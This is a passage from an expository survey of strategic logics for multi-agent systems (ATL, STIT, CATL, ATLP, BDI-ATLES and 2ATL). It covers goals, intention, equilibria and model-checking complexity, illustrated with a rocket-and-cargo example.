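| X roL | yes | yes | no |
| X X roL | yes | no | yes |
| G roL | yes | no | yes |
| G nofuel | yes | no | yes |
| G ¬caP | yes | no | yes |
| F caR | no | no | no |

The first two rows illustrate the second half of the definition. With an empty tank, the rocket will be in London one step from now whatever anyone does, so agent 3 cannot have this as a goal. Two steps from now the rocket could be in Paris, so staying in London for two steps counts as a goal.

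The problem is in the fifth row, where the cargo starts in London and the rocket never leaves, so the cargo never gets to Paris. Agent 3 therefore has the goal of keeping the cargo out of Paris, even if it knows nothing about the cargo and idles only to avoid work.

The lazy agent's goals also depend on where the rocket is. At state 3, the rocket is in Paris with an empty tank, and agent 3's goal is to keep it there, G roP. At state 2, the tank is full, so agents 1 and 2 can fly to Paris or stay, and agent 3 has neither G roL nor G roP as a goal. It does have the goal that once the rocket gets to Paris, it stays there forever, since nobody will refuel it for the flight back. The diligent agent does not have this goal, so the two agents' goals differ at state 2 even though both intend to idle there.

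### Why the strategy does not reveal the purpose

In this example, looking more closely at what agent 3's strategy guarantees cannot separate its purpose from the side effects. From state 1, agent 3 can guarantee G nofuel only by never fuelling the rocket. The same is true of G roL, because another agent may fly the rocket away once the tank is full, and of G ¬caP, as the earlier calculation of agent 3's blocking plan showed. Every strategy that guarantees one of the three therefore guarantees all of them, so a definition based only on what agent 3's strategy guarantees from state 1 must count all three as goals or none.

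The strategy does contain more information, because it prescribes an action in every state, including states that the system will not reach. A saboteur in agent 3's place who wants to keep the cargo out of Paris would, like the lazy agent, never fuel the rocket. But in states 7 and 8, where the rocket is in Paris with the cargo aboard, the saboteur would vote to load in order to cancel a vote to unload, while the lazy agent would still idle.

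Starting in state 1, neither agent reaches state 7 or 8, so their strategies have the same outcomes and the definition gives them the same goals. Bratman's two bombers likewise kill the same people if the children stay, though they would act differently if the children had moved.

Evaluating the goals at state 7 does not help either. The saboteur has one vote there and agents 1 and 2 have two, so the saboteur cannot guarantee that the cargo stays in the rocket. Under the definition, it therefore no longer has the goal of keeping the cargo out of Paris, even though it starts to act on that goal in this state.

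### Trying without a guarantee

Agent 1 has the same problem when it tries to deliver the cargo. In an example about equilibrium, Jamroga and colleagues give it a strategy called "carry", in which it loads the cargo in states 1, 2 and 5, moves the rocket in states 4 and 6, unloads in states 7 and 8, and otherwise idles. Anyone watching would assume it wants the cargo in Paris.

But agent 1 does not have the goal F caP at state 1, because agent 3 might never fuel the rocket. Agent 1 alone can enforce F caP only in states where the cargo is already in Paris. F caP is inevitable in those states, so it fails the second half of the definition. Agent 1 therefore never has this goal, whatever its strategy.

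Whether a coalition has the goal depends on how cautious its strategy is. Suppose agent 1 follows "carry" and agent 3 is diligent. In state 1, agent 1 votes to load while agent 3 fuels the rocket, so agent 2 can cancel the loading by voting to unload. This leads to state 2, where agent 2 can keep doing this forever, so agents 1 and 3 together do not have the goal F caP. They do have it if they follow Jamroga's plan, in which both vote to load in state 1.

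If agent 2 also intends to idle, the strategies of all three agents together produce one path:

1, 6, 7, 12, 12, …

The coalition of all three then has the goal F caP. It also has as a goal everything else that is true of this path but was not bound to happen. For example, agent 3 refuels the rocket in state 7, so the three agents have the goal that the rocket is at some point in Paris with a full tank.

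In general, Goal_A φ implies that A can enforce φ in the ordinary ATL sense, because A's intended strategy does so. The definition therefore does not allow A to have a goal that it cannot enforce.

It also follows that two agents can never have contradictory goals. If agent 3 guarantees G ¬caP whatever the others do, then no strategy of agent 1 can guarantee F caP. Yet it is common for one agent to want to deliver the cargo and another to want to prevent it.

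Collective goals are also counterintuitive. A coalition has all the goals of its individual members, because whatever agent 3 guarantees alone, it still guarantees as part of a group. If agent 3 is lazy and agent 1 follows "carry", together they have the goal of keeping the rocket in London, even though agent 1 keeps loading it for a flight.

### The definition against Bratman's tests

The seven tests drawn from Bratman's account of intention give these results:

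| Test | Does Goal_A pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| means | no | an agent has the goal only once its strategy already contains the means |
| filter | yes | everything a strategy guarantees is true on the same paths |
| conduct | yes | agents do only what they intend |
| stability | no | the model does not record when or why an agent would change its strategy |
| doubt | no | the strategy has to guarantee success |
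| side effects | no | every avoidable consequence that the strategy guarantees is a goal |
| aiming | partly | a player can intend the shots without having the goal of hitting either target, but the logic cannot express what the shots are for |

The failure on means arises because ATL+I derives an agent's goals from its intended strategy. Bratman intends to fly home before he looks for a way to the airport. In ATL+I, a strategy that leaves open whether he gets to the airport does not guarantee the flight, so he does not yet have the goal. He acquires it only once his strategy ensures that he gets there, which is too late for the goal to prompt him to look for a way.

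ATL+I leaves less room for doubt than Cohen and Levesque's theory, because it requires that agents be unable to fail rather than only believe that they will succeed.

Jamroga and colleagues acknowledge the problem with side effects, calling the definition "somewhat preliminary" because it does not fully address unwelcome but inevitable consequences of what an agent intends to do. They leave the matter to future work. The problem also arises when an agent is indifferent to a consequence, as the lazy agent 3 may be to the cargo.

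### Revising intentions

ATL+I can describe what happens when agents change their strategies. In one example, b holds assets in company a. If b does not sell them for some time, the company can carry out a recovery plan, after which it can avoid bankruptcy whatever b does. The formula first supposes that b follows the strategy of not selling. Later, inside the scope of a temporal operator, it supposes that b follows "any".

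But the formula only describes the consequences of a change. ATL+I does not represent beliefs, so it cannot express that b sells because b has learned something. Agent 1 may keep loading the rocket forever, and no rule of the logic connects its strategy with what it knows about agent 3.

The same three logicians took up this problem in *Towards a Theory of Intention Revision* (2007). They argue that one cannot study changes of intention in isolation, because intentions depend on what an agent believes about the future and about its own abilities. Their model of an agent's mental state therefore includes beliefs, and they define operations that revise intentions within it. This addresses the test of stability, where ATL+I helps least. If agent 1 comes to believe that nobody will ever fuel the rocket, a theory of this kind can treat that belief as a reason to give up the delivery.

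### Seeing to it that something happens

Philosophers of action had already developed a logic with a similar definition, called STIT, short for "seeing to it that". In 1988, Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed paraphrasing sentences about actions in this form, so that "Ishmael sailed on board the Pequod" becomes "Ishmael sees to it that Ishmael sailed on board the Pequod".

Broersen, Herzig and Troquard, in *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency*, explain how this works. At each moment, several courses of events are still possible, and an agent's choice rules some of them out. In the simplest version, A sees to it that φ if φ is true on all the courses of events that A's present choice leaves open. We can write this as [A]φ. The deliberative version adds that φ is not already settled:

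```
A deliberatively sees to it that φ   =   [A]φ  ∧  (φ is not true on every course of events still possible)
```

This has the same form as Goal_A but concerns a single choice instead of a strategy. When agent 3 idles in state 1, it deliberatively sees to it that X nofuel, because nobody else could have filled the tank. It does not see to it that G roL, because it can still fuel the rocket later.

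Extending the definition from choices to strategies is not straightforward, because different strategies can produce the same path. For example, if agents 1 and 2 idle, the path is 1, 1, 1, … both when agent 3 is lazy and when it idles in state 1 but would fuel the rocket as soon as the cargo is aboard. Only the lazy strategy guarantees that the rocket never leaves, since under the other strategy agent 3 would fuel the rocket if agent 1 loaded the cargo. The path alone therefore does not determine what agent 3 is seeing to.

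John Horty avoided this difficulty by allowing only a combined operator, "A has a strategy by which it sees to it that φ". Broersen and colleagues prove that this operator can replace ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ. If time passes in discrete steps and the choices of all agents together determine the next moment, an ATL formula can be true in some model exactly when its STIT translation can.

In *A STIT-extension of ATL*, the same three logicians take the combined operator apart. They evaluate formulas at a pair consisting of a state and a strategy, so that [A]φ means that the strategy A is now performing guarantees φ. The formula ◇_A ψ means that ψ is true for at least one strategy of A, and □_A ψ that it is true for all of them. The ATL operator then has two parts:

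```
⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ   =   ◇_A [A]φ
```

ATL can express only the combination, which means that a strategy exists. The second part alone means that A is performing one. So [3]G roL is true of the lazy agent at state 1 and false of the agent that waits for the cargo.

Broersen and colleagues distinguish performing a strategy from being committed to it, and their logic covers only performance. One might object that nobody can be said to perform a long strategy now, since someone who sets out for the railway station may change his mind halfway and go for a beer. They answer that we could not call him committed to going to the station, or believe that he is going there, unless we understood what it would be to carry out that strategy.

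The separate quantifiers also repair a limitation of ATL+I, which can suppose a strategy only if the language has a name for it. The connection between agent 3's goals becomes a formula that is true at state 1:

```
□_3 ( [3]G roL  ↔  [3]G ¬caP )
```

Any strategy of agent 3 that guarantees the rocket stays in London also guarantees the cargo stays out of Paris, and vice versa. Broersen (2009), in *Making strategies more explicit (but not too much)*, argues that ATL is too weak to verify several important properties of multi-agent systems because it does not support this kind of reasoning, which is conditional on the strategy an agent performs.

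STIT alone does not solve the side-effect problem, because it leaves out mental states by design. Belnap stressed that it applies equally well to a process that makes random choices. Since Goal_A has the same form as the deliberative version of STIT, it is better understood as defining what an agent ensures than what it intends.

Adding knowledge to the logic brings it somewhat closer to expressing intention. Broersen and colleagues let K_a range over pairs of states and strategies, so that K_a [a]φ means that a knowingly sees to it that φ. If agent 3 has never heard of the cargo, K_3 [3]G ¬caP is false, although [3]G ¬caP is true. The order of the operators also distinguishes the two kinds of ability in the example of the prisoner with two passwords. K_a ◇_a [a]φ means that a knows it has a successful strategy, and ◇_a K_a [a]φ means that a has a strategy that it would know to be successful.

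Requiring knowledge excludes only the side effects that an agent does not foresee. Strategic Bomber knows that his bombs will kill the children. *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (2011) therefore distinguishes what an agent does, what it knowingly does and what it intentionally does. The distinction is motivated by criminal law, where one textbook lists five degrees of intent in American law alone. The side-effect problem then concerns how knowingly doing something relates to doing it intentionally. Weakening the knowledge requirement allows for actions that fail, and weakening it further allows for attempts, such as agent 1 loading a rocket that may never fly. But intention is then a separate component again, and one can no longer read it off a strategy.

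## When the other agents have goals of their own

In the rocket example, agent 1 cannot guarantee delivery alone, partly because agent 3 might never fuel the rocket. An ability claim must hold whatever the agents outside the coalition do, even if agent 3 never fuels the rocket. Whether the claim should have to cover that case depends on who agent 3 is.

Every possible behaviour of the outsiders matters if they may be hostile, since an attacker will look for the one that the designer ignored. The same is true if the designer knows nothing about them, as when a component will later run inside systems that do not exist yet.

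But suppose agent 3 earns a bonus for a full tank. It then has its own reason to fuel the rocket, so a claim that fails only because agent 3 might idle forever is a poor guide to what agent 1 can achieve. Enqvist and Goranko (2022), in *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games*, call ATL's demand that a coalition succeed whatever the other agents do "somewhat extreme" because real agents usually both cooperate and compete.

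### Supposing that another agent follows a strategy

The simplest way to weaken the demand is to assume that a particular outsider follows a particular strategy. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2005), in *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning*, add an operator for this to ATL and call the result CATL, for "counterfactual ATL":

```
q ⊨ C_a(σ, φ)   iff   φ is true at q after we delete every action
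                      of agent a that strategy σ does not prescribe
```

In state 1, agents 2 and 3 cannot guarantee delivery, because agent 1 can always cancel agent 3's vote to load. If agent 1 commits to idling, they can. Agent 3 loads the cargo and fuels the rocket, and agent 2 then flies it to Paris and unloads. So these two formulas are both true at state 1:

```
¬⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩F caP
C_1(nop, ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩F caP)
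```

Commitments in CATL are irrevocable, whereas in ATL+I a later supposition can replace an earlier one. Checking a formula in either logic takes about as long as in ATL.

CATL leaves open which strategy to suppose. Knowing the other agent's preferences can help, as van der Hoek and colleagues show with a single round of the rocket game. Agent 2 idles, and the cargo contains material that could incriminate agent 1 in France. Agent 1 would most like the cargo to be aboard a rocket that cannot fly. Agent 3 prefers a full tank and no cargo aboard. Starting from state 1, their payoffs are as follows, with agent 1's first:

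| | Agent 3 idles | Agent 3 loads | Agent 3 fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 idles | 0, 1 | 7, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Agent 1 loads | 7, 0 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Agent 1 unloads | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |

Fuelling is best for agent 3 whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 should expect it to fuel. Agent 1 would then get 1 by idling or unloading, and nothing by loading. If agent 3 idled instead, agent 1 should load and get 7.

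### Equilibrium when goals are path formulas

Often no agent has an action that is best whatever the others do. Game theorists then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The table above has an equilibrium where agent 3 fuels and agent 1 idles, and another where agent 3 fuels and agent 1 unloads.

This idea carries over to temporal goals. Let each agent a have a path formula η_a as its goal. A strategy profile σ gives every agent one strategy, so it produces a single path from a state q. Agent a wins if η_a is true of that path. Then:

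```
σ is a Nash equilibrium at q   iff   no agent that loses under σ
                                     could win by changing only its own strategy
```

Agents can also have numerical payoffs at the states they pass through. Jamroga and colleagues use such payoffs in a version of the rocket game that never ends:

| States | Where the cargo is | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3, tank empty | Agent 3, tank full |
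|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | London | – | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5, 6 | in the rocket, in London | – | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 7, 8 | in the rocket, in Paris | – | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| 9–12 | Paris | 1 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

A dash means the agent has no payoff there. Agent 1 wants the cargo delivered, agent 2 wants it kept out of Paris, and agent 3 wants a full tank and, less strongly, no cargo aboard.

The game has no final state, so we have to decide which payoffs along a path count. In an F-equilibrium, an agent that changes only its own strategy cannot raise the highest payoff it is sure to reach at some point. In a G-equilibrium, such a change cannot raise the payoff that the agent never falls below.

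Suppose the game starts in state 1, agent 1 follows "carry", agent 2 idles, and agent 3 fuels the rocket whenever the tank is empty. The path is the same as before, and the payoffs along it are:

| State | 1 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

This profile is an F-equilibrium, because each agent at some point gets the highest payoff the game offers it. Agent 2 gets its 1 at the start, which is enough, even though it then gets −3 forever. The profile is not a G-equilibrium. If agent 2 voted to unload at every step, it would cancel agent 1's vote, the cargo would stay in London, and agent 2 would always get 1.

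Suppose the game starts in state 6, with the cargo aboard and the tank full, and everyone idles. These strategies form a G-equilibrium. Agents 2 and 3 get 1 forever, and agent 3 cannot be sure of always getting more because it gets only 1 in state 6. Agent 1 has no payoff in state 6, so no strategy can give it a payoff at every point. But the strategies do not form an F-equilibrium, because agent 1 could fly to Paris and unload the cargo while the others idle.

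Both results are odd because the same operator applies to all three agents. Agent 1 wants something to happen eventually, while agent 2 wants something never to happen. With separate path formulas, we can give agent 1 the goal F caP, agent 2 the goal G ¬caP and agent 3 the goal F fuelOK. From state 1, there are now equilibria with opposite outcomes:

- Agents 1 and 3 follow their joint plan from the backward iteration, so agent 3 first votes to load instead of fuelling at once as it did above. The cargo gets to Paris. Agent 2 loses, but nothing it could do would stop them.
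- Agent 1 follows "carry", agent 2 always votes to unload, and agent 3 only fuels. The cargo stays in London. Agent 1 loses, but it cannot outvote agent 2 alone.

Agent 1 plays "carry", its part of the joint plan, in both equilibria. The outcomes differ because of agent 3, which wins either way and so has no reason to prefer either one.

### Keeping only rational play

Equilibrium can also be part of an ability claim. Bulling, Jamroga and Dix, in *Reasoning about Temporal Properties of Rational Play*, extend ATL to ATLP, "ATL with plausibility". An ATLP formula can restrict attention to a set ω of strategy profiles that are plausible, for instance because they are equilibria:

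```
q ⊨ (set-pl ω) Pl ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ   iff   A has a joint strategy s that is part of some
                                 profile in ω, and φ is true of the path from q
                                 under every profile in ω that contains s
```

The operator "set-pl" selects the plausible profiles, and "Pl" restricts the agents to them. The coalition must therefore choose a plausible strategy, but it only has to succeed against plausible responses.

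ATLP can also define the set ω. Profile σ contains a best response for agent a if this formula is true:

```
(set-pl σ[others]) Pl ( ⟨⟨a⟩⟩η_a  →  (set-pl σ) ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩η_a )
```

The first operator fixes the other agents' strategies as in σ and leaves agent a free to choose its own. The formula then requires that if a can achieve its goal, it already does so under σ. The profile σ is an equilibrium if the formula is true for every agent. Other formulas define other standards of rationality, so a modeller can compare their consequences.

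Bulling and colleagues do this with a game in which two players each show heads or tails. If both show heads, both win a prize. If both show tails, only player 2 wins. If they show different sides, nobody wins. The game repeats forever, but strategies depend only on the current state, so each player picks one side and shows it every round. Each player's goal is to win a prize at some point.

| Plausible play | Profiles (player 1, player 2) | What follows |
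|---|---|---|
| anything | all four | player 2 can stop player 1 from winning, but cannot guarantee a prize for itself |
| no dominated strategies | heads–heads, heads–tails | player 2 decides whether both win or neither does |
| no dominated strategies, and each player expects this of the other | heads–heads | both win |
| Nash equilibrium | heads–heads, tails–tails | player 2 wins, while player 1 may or may not |

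Tails is a dominated strategy for player 1, who can never win with tails but might win with heads. If tails is removed, player 2 controls the result. Both players choosing tails is still an equilibrium, because player 1 would still lose if it alone switched to heads.

In the rocket game, assuming equilibrium does not help agent 1 with the goals given above. Whatever strategy agent 1 chooses, there is an equilibrium in which agent 2 always votes to unload, agent 3 only fuels, and the cargo stays in London. So the formula (set-pl ω) Pl ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F caP is false at state 1 when ω is the set of equilibria.

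Checking whether a property holds under such assumptions can take far more computation than checking ATL. When the assumption is equilibrium, the problem is called rational verification. For basic ATLP formulas, the algorithm has to find a plausible strategy for the coalition and then check that no plausible response defeats it. Bulling and colleagues show that this problem is complete for Δ₃ᴾ, a class believed to contain problems harder than those in NP. The problem takes only polynomial time if there are few plausible profiles, or if plausibility just limits each agent's actions separately in each state. Equilibrium does not limit actions separately, because whether an agent's strategy is part of an equilibrium depends on the other agents' strategies.

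### One joint strategy that protects several goals

Agents often want to cooperate without putting themselves at the others' mercy. The logic of Enqvist and Goranko expresses this with an operator that assigns a goal γ(C) to each coalition C:

```
q ⊨ ⟨[γ]⟩   iff   there is a strategy profile s such that, for every coalition C,
                  γ(C) is true of every path from q on which
                  the members of C follow their parts of s
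```

Coalitions without a goal of their own get a trivial one. If only one coalition has a nontrivial goal, the formula means the same as the ATL claim for that coalition.

In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each keep data behind a password and want to exchange passwords, but neither trusts the other. Let H_A mean that Alice has access to Bob's data and H_B that Bob has access to hers. The formula is:

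```
⟨[ {A,B} ▷ F (H_A ∧ H_B);   A ▷ G (H_B → H_A);   B ▷ G (H_A → H_B) ]⟩
```

The first part requires that Alice and Bob both get access if they follow the plan. The remaining two parts each protect one of them if the other does not follow the plan. For example, Alice's strategy alone must ensure that Bob never has access to her data unless she has access to his.

Whether the formula is true depends on what Alice and Bob can do. Suppose each can only send a password or wait at each step. All three goals are then enforceable separately. They can exchange passwords by both sending them, Alice can protect herself by never sending hers, and Bob can do the same. But the formula is false, because in any plan for an exchange, someone must send a password without yet having the other's, and the other may then wait. If they can instead deposit their passwords with a service that releases both once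 it has both, the formula is true.

The order of moves can matter too. Enqvist and Goranko adapt a puzzle in which three sheep and three wolves must cross a river in a boat that holds two animals, and the wolves eat any sheep they outnumber. There is a plan that gets everyone across safely. But if all the animals choose at the same time, a wolf that should cross first with a sheep can stay behind, leaving two sheep with three wolves. If the wolves choose first in each round, the sheep can react to any departure from the plan and have a strategy that protects them.

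To react properly, an agent may need to know who deviated from the plan. Suppose agent 1 must secure one goal together with agent 2 and another together with agent 3. If agent 3 deviates, agent 1 must still secure the goal it shares with agent 2, and vice versa. Both deviations may lead to the same state, so Enqvist and Goranko let strategies depend on past actions as well as past states, which would make no difference in ordinary ATL.

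### Unknown goals and irrational opponents

A modeller needs to know the agents' goals to compute an equilibrium, and can rely on it only if the agents can be expected to pursue those goals rationally. But the modeller may be wrong about an agent's goals, or the agent may make mistakes.

Bulling and colleagues partly answer this by treating plausibility as broader than rationality, so the set of plausible profiles can also come from learning or from common knowledge about how agents behave. ATLP also has an operator, Pl_B, which restricts the agents in B and lets all others do anything. They suggest using it when there is no information about the opponents, or when some agents are known not to act rationally.

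The modeller must still choose which profiles are plausible. ATLP uses the same set for all agents and has no operators for knowledge or uncertainty, so it cannot express that agent 1 is unsure what agent 2 wants. A cautious modeller could repeat the check for each goal that agent 2 might have. CATL avoids assumptions about goals, but it requires a complete strategy for the agent in question, which may be even harder to know.

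Anyone who treats only equilibria as plausible also implicitly assumes some coordination between the players. Under this assumption, it is true in ATLP that player 1 can guarantee itself a prize in the game of heads and tails, because once player 1 chooses heads, the only equilibrium left is the one where player 2 also shows heads. Bulling and colleagues admit that this may seem strange, and attribute it to the implicit coordination. If a game has no equilibrium, as when one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they do not, the set of plausible profiles is empty. Every claim of the form Pl ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is then false, so the logic gives no predictions about the game.

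Enqvist and Goranko object to using Nash equilibrium at all when agents can only win or lose. An agent that is losing anyway has no reason to keep to its strategy, because deviating cannot make its result worse. In the tails–tails equilibrium, for example, player 1 loses and would do no worse by switching to heads, but player 2 would then lose as well. Player 2's win therefore depends on player 1 continuing to cooperate for no gain.

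Enqvist and Goranko propose a "co-equilibrium" instead. This is a strategy profile that achieves a common goal if everyone follows it, and in which each agent's own strategy also guarantees that agent's individual goal, whatever the others do. No agent then needs to know what the others want or whether they are rational, but every individual goal has to be enforceable in ATL's original sense. Enqvist and Goranko acknowledge that this ideal is often unattainable. For example, there is no co-equilibrium from state 1 of the rocket game if agent 1's individual goal is F caP, because agent 1 cannot enforce that goal alone.

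## Checking what an agent can do, will do and would do

Suppose an engineer has to find out whether the rocket's cargo will get to Paris. She could check any of three things about the goal F caP:

- whether a coalition has a strategy that guarantees it, which is the ability claim ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F caP
- whether it is true on every run of the programs that the agents actually execute
- whether it is true when every agent pursues its own goal rationally

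At state 1, agents 1 and 3 can guarantee delivery, so ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F caP is true. But this leaves open what the agents' programs will do. Suppose agent 1 follows "carry", which loads the cargo, flies it to Paris and unloads it whenever possible. The result then depends on the other two programs:

| Agent 2's program | Agent 3's program | Runs from state 1 | F caP on every run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always idles | always idles | 1, 5, 5, 5, … | no |
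| always idles | fuels whenever the tank is empty | 1, 6, 7, 12, 12, … | yes |
| may do anything | fuels whenever the tank is empty | several, including 1, 2, 2, 2, … | no |

The ability claim is true in all three rows. The reverse inference is valid because if F caP is true on every run in which agents 1 and 3 follow their programs, whatever agent 2 does, then those programs form a successful strategy, so ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F caP is true.

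The answers change again if we assume that the agents are rational and so play an equilibrium. Suppose, as before, that agent 1 wants F caP, agent 2 wants G ¬caP and agent 3 wants F fuelOK. The cargo gets to Paris in some equilibria and stays in London in others, but F fuelOK is true in all of them, because agent 3 can fill the tank in the first step whatever the others do. F fuelOK is still false on the run in the first row, where agent 3's program does not serve that goal.

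Checking the agents one at a time can also mislead. None of the three can violate G ¬caP alone from state 1, but agents 1 and 3 can do so together. Alur and colleagues point out that a property is an invariant of the whole system only if no component can violate it alone, but that this condition is not sufficient.

### What the checks cost

Model checking means computing whether a formula is true in a given model. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, survey how hard this is in the worst case. Their results use these complexity classes, from the easiest to the hardest:

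- P: the time is polynomial in the size of the input.
- Δ₂ᴾ: the time would be polynomial if a program could get the answer to any problem in NP, such as Boolean satisfiability, in a single step.
- PSPACE: the memory is polynomial, but the time may be exponential.
- 2EXPTIME: the time may be doubly exponential.

The table below gives the complexity of each problem, with a model's size measured by its number of transitions. Every decidable problem in the table is complete for its class, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in that class.

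| Logic | Agents' information | Agents' memory | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | not relevant | not relevant | P |
| LTL | not relevant | not relevant | PSPACE |
| ATL | full | with or without | P |
| ATL | partial | without | Δ₂ᴾ |
| ATL | partial | with | undecidable |
| ATL* | full or partial | without | PSPACE |
| ATL* | full | with | 2EXPTIME |
| ATL* | partial | with | undecidable |

The time needed to check an LTL goal grows exponentially with the length of the formula but only linearly with the size of the model, so checking a short goal can be practical even in a large model.

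With partial information, the backward iteration can violate uniformity, so an algorithm has to test whole strategies. To test a uniform memoryless strategy, it deletes the actions the strategy rules out and checks a CTL formula in the remaining model, or a CTL* formula for ATL*. This works because a memoryless strategy is a finite table. A strategy with memory needs an entry for each of infinitely many histories, so the method doesn't apply to it.

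"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and formula. Alur and colleagues stated the undecidability result for ATL in 2002, but Bulling and colleagues still listed it as a conjecture because they knew of no formal proof. *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) cites a 2011 paper on the result by Dima and Tiplea. An engineer may still be able to check the particular formulas she needs. Alur and colleagues identify a special case that can be decided in exponential time.

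Partial information complicates checking even when the goal concerns only the next state. Bulling and colleagues originally claimed that such goals can be checked in polynomial time by looking for one joint action that works in every state the coalition considers possible. But if agent 1 cannot tell two states apart and agent 2 can, agent 2 may act differently in each, so this search can miss a strategy that works. An erratum corrects the claim. The problem is in P for coalitions of up to two agents, but NP-hard for larger ones.

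### Why "linear time" is misleading

With full information, checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula. Authors often call this linear time, but Jamroga and Dix object in *Model Checking Abilities of Agents* that the size of the model is usually exponential in the number of agents.

A model with n states, k agents and at most d actions per agent can have n·dᵏ transitions. In state 1 of the rocket example, the agents have 18 combinations of actions. If we add ten dockworkers, each of whom can vote to load the cargo or stay idle, the model still has twelve states, but state 1 has 18 × 2¹⁰ = 18,432 combinations. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* notes that in the models used for CTL, by contrast, the number of transitions is at most the square of the number of states.

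The number of states can also grow quickly. The rocket example has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states, but with ten separate pieces of cargo it would have 2 × 2 × 3¹⁰ = 236,196.

Engineers therefore describe large systems by rules instead of listing every transition. The problem then looks harder, because its input is so much shorter. Bulling and colleagues compare three ways of measuring the input:

| Logic | Transitions | States and agents | Agents and their local states |
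|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | P | Δ₂ᴾ | PSPACE |
| ATL, full information | P | Δ₃ᴾ | EXPTIME |
| ATL, partial information, no memory | Δ₂ᴾ | Δ₃ᴾ | PSPACE |

The middle column assumes a compact rule for the transitions. In the last column, the input describes each agent separately, and a system state combines all the agents' local states. EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time, and Δ₃ᴾ is like Δ₂ᴾ but with access to answers from a class believed to be harder than NP.

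Even one backward step is hard when the transition rule is compact. Suppose each agent chooses the value of one variable in a Boolean formula, and the next state is labelled "yes" if the formula is true. Then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X yes is true exactly when coalition A can choose values that make the formula true whatever the other agents choose. Each extra agent doubles the number of combinations but adds only one variable to the description.

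In the last column, partial information makes checking easier. An agent that observes everything can react to every state of the whole system, while an agent that observes only its own local state has far fewer strategies to search through. Bulling and colleagues add that models with full information can also have shorter descriptions, because they need not record what each agent can observe. Part of the difference therefore comes from how the input is measured. *Easy Yet Hard* points out more generally that measuring the input differently can produce different complexity results for the same problem, and that these results are often far from how hard the problem is in practice.

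### Fitting ATL to agent programs

An agent's program can permit less than the agent is able to do but more than it actually does. A BDI program often leaves several plans open at once. ATLantis generates such plans from an ATL formula, but one can also check what an existing plan library allows.

*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) uses a logic called BDI-ATLES, in which a plan consists of a condition, an action and a goal. An agent may use a plan if it believes the condition and has the goal. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_{ω,ϱ} φ means that coalition A can enforce φ when certain agents have the plans listed in ω and the goals listed in ϱ, and act only on those plans. Agents not listed may take any legal action.

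Their example is a race for gold. The places A, B and C lie in a row, with the gold at C and a depot at B. The player starts at B and an opponent at A. To win, the player has to bring the gold to the depot. It can do so by moving right, picking up the gold, moving left and dropping it, but its library must contain plans for moving, collecting and depositing. A programmer can test the library with this formula, where φ is F win:

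```
⟨⟨player⟩⟩_{∅,∅} φ   →   ⟨⟨player⟩⟩_{ω,ϱ} φ
```

The left side means the player can physically guarantee a win, and the right side means it can do so with its plans and goals. If the library has no plan for picking up gold, the left side is true and the right side is false. The programmer then knows the fault is in the player's plans or goals, not in the game.

When the coalition is empty, the formula is a check of the programs themselves. If all the agents have plans and goals, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩_{ω,ϱ} φ means that φ is true on every run their plans allow, whichever plans they choose.

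Under Yadav and Sardina's checking algorithm, giving a coalition's members more plans can reduce what the coalition can enforce, although they state that it never does. This is because the algorithm lets a BDI agent idle only when none of its plans applies. Suppose agent 3 in the rocket example has the goal of a full tank but no plans. It has to idle, so it guarantees that the rocket stays in London. If we add the plan "when the tank is empty, fuel the rocket", it has to fuel the rocket in state 1, and another agent can then fly the rocket to Paris.

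Checking takes time exponential in the number of agents and goals, because the algorithm records which goals each agent has yet to achieve. For one agent with ten goals, it can need 1,024 copies of each state. The time is polynomial if the agents only have conditions to restore after a violation, for example by refuelling when the tank runs low. The logic assumes that every agent can observe everything and that each plan is a single action.

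Dastani and Jamroga, in *Reasoning about Strategic Properties of Multi-Agent Programs*, deal with two other features of real programs: agents may have false beliefs, and they don't act in lockstep. Their logic, 2ATL, is for programs in a simplified version of the agent language 2APL. Each transition is the action of a single agent, and the actions of different agents can alternate in any order. An agent's strategy may depend only on its own current beliefs, goals and plans. One of their example formulas is

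```
⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ ( G clean  ∧  F tower )
```

It verifies that agents 1 and 2 have a joint strategy for building a tower of blocks while always keeping the floor clean. It does not verify that they know which strategy works, since neither agent has to know that the other exists.

Whether such a claim is true can depend on the order in which agents act. In the rocket example, agents 1 and 3 get the cargo aboard by voting together against agent 2. If only one agent acts at a time, agent 2 may get the next turn each time the cargo is loaded, and unload it. In that version, ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F caP is false at state 1, even if every agent gets infinitely many turns.

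2ATL does not guarantee that every agent gets turns, because Dastani and Jamroga leave fairness to later work. This is a serious limitation for goals such as F tower. If a third agent can keep acting forever, there is a run on which agents 1 and 2 never act, so the claim is false unless the tower already stands. G clean does not have this problem, although a third agent might still dirty the floor.

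Checking plain 2ATL is Δ₂ᴾ-complete in the number of transitions and PSPACE-complete in the size of the program. Dastani and Jamroga conclude that checking is feasible only for relatively small programs.

### Rational verification

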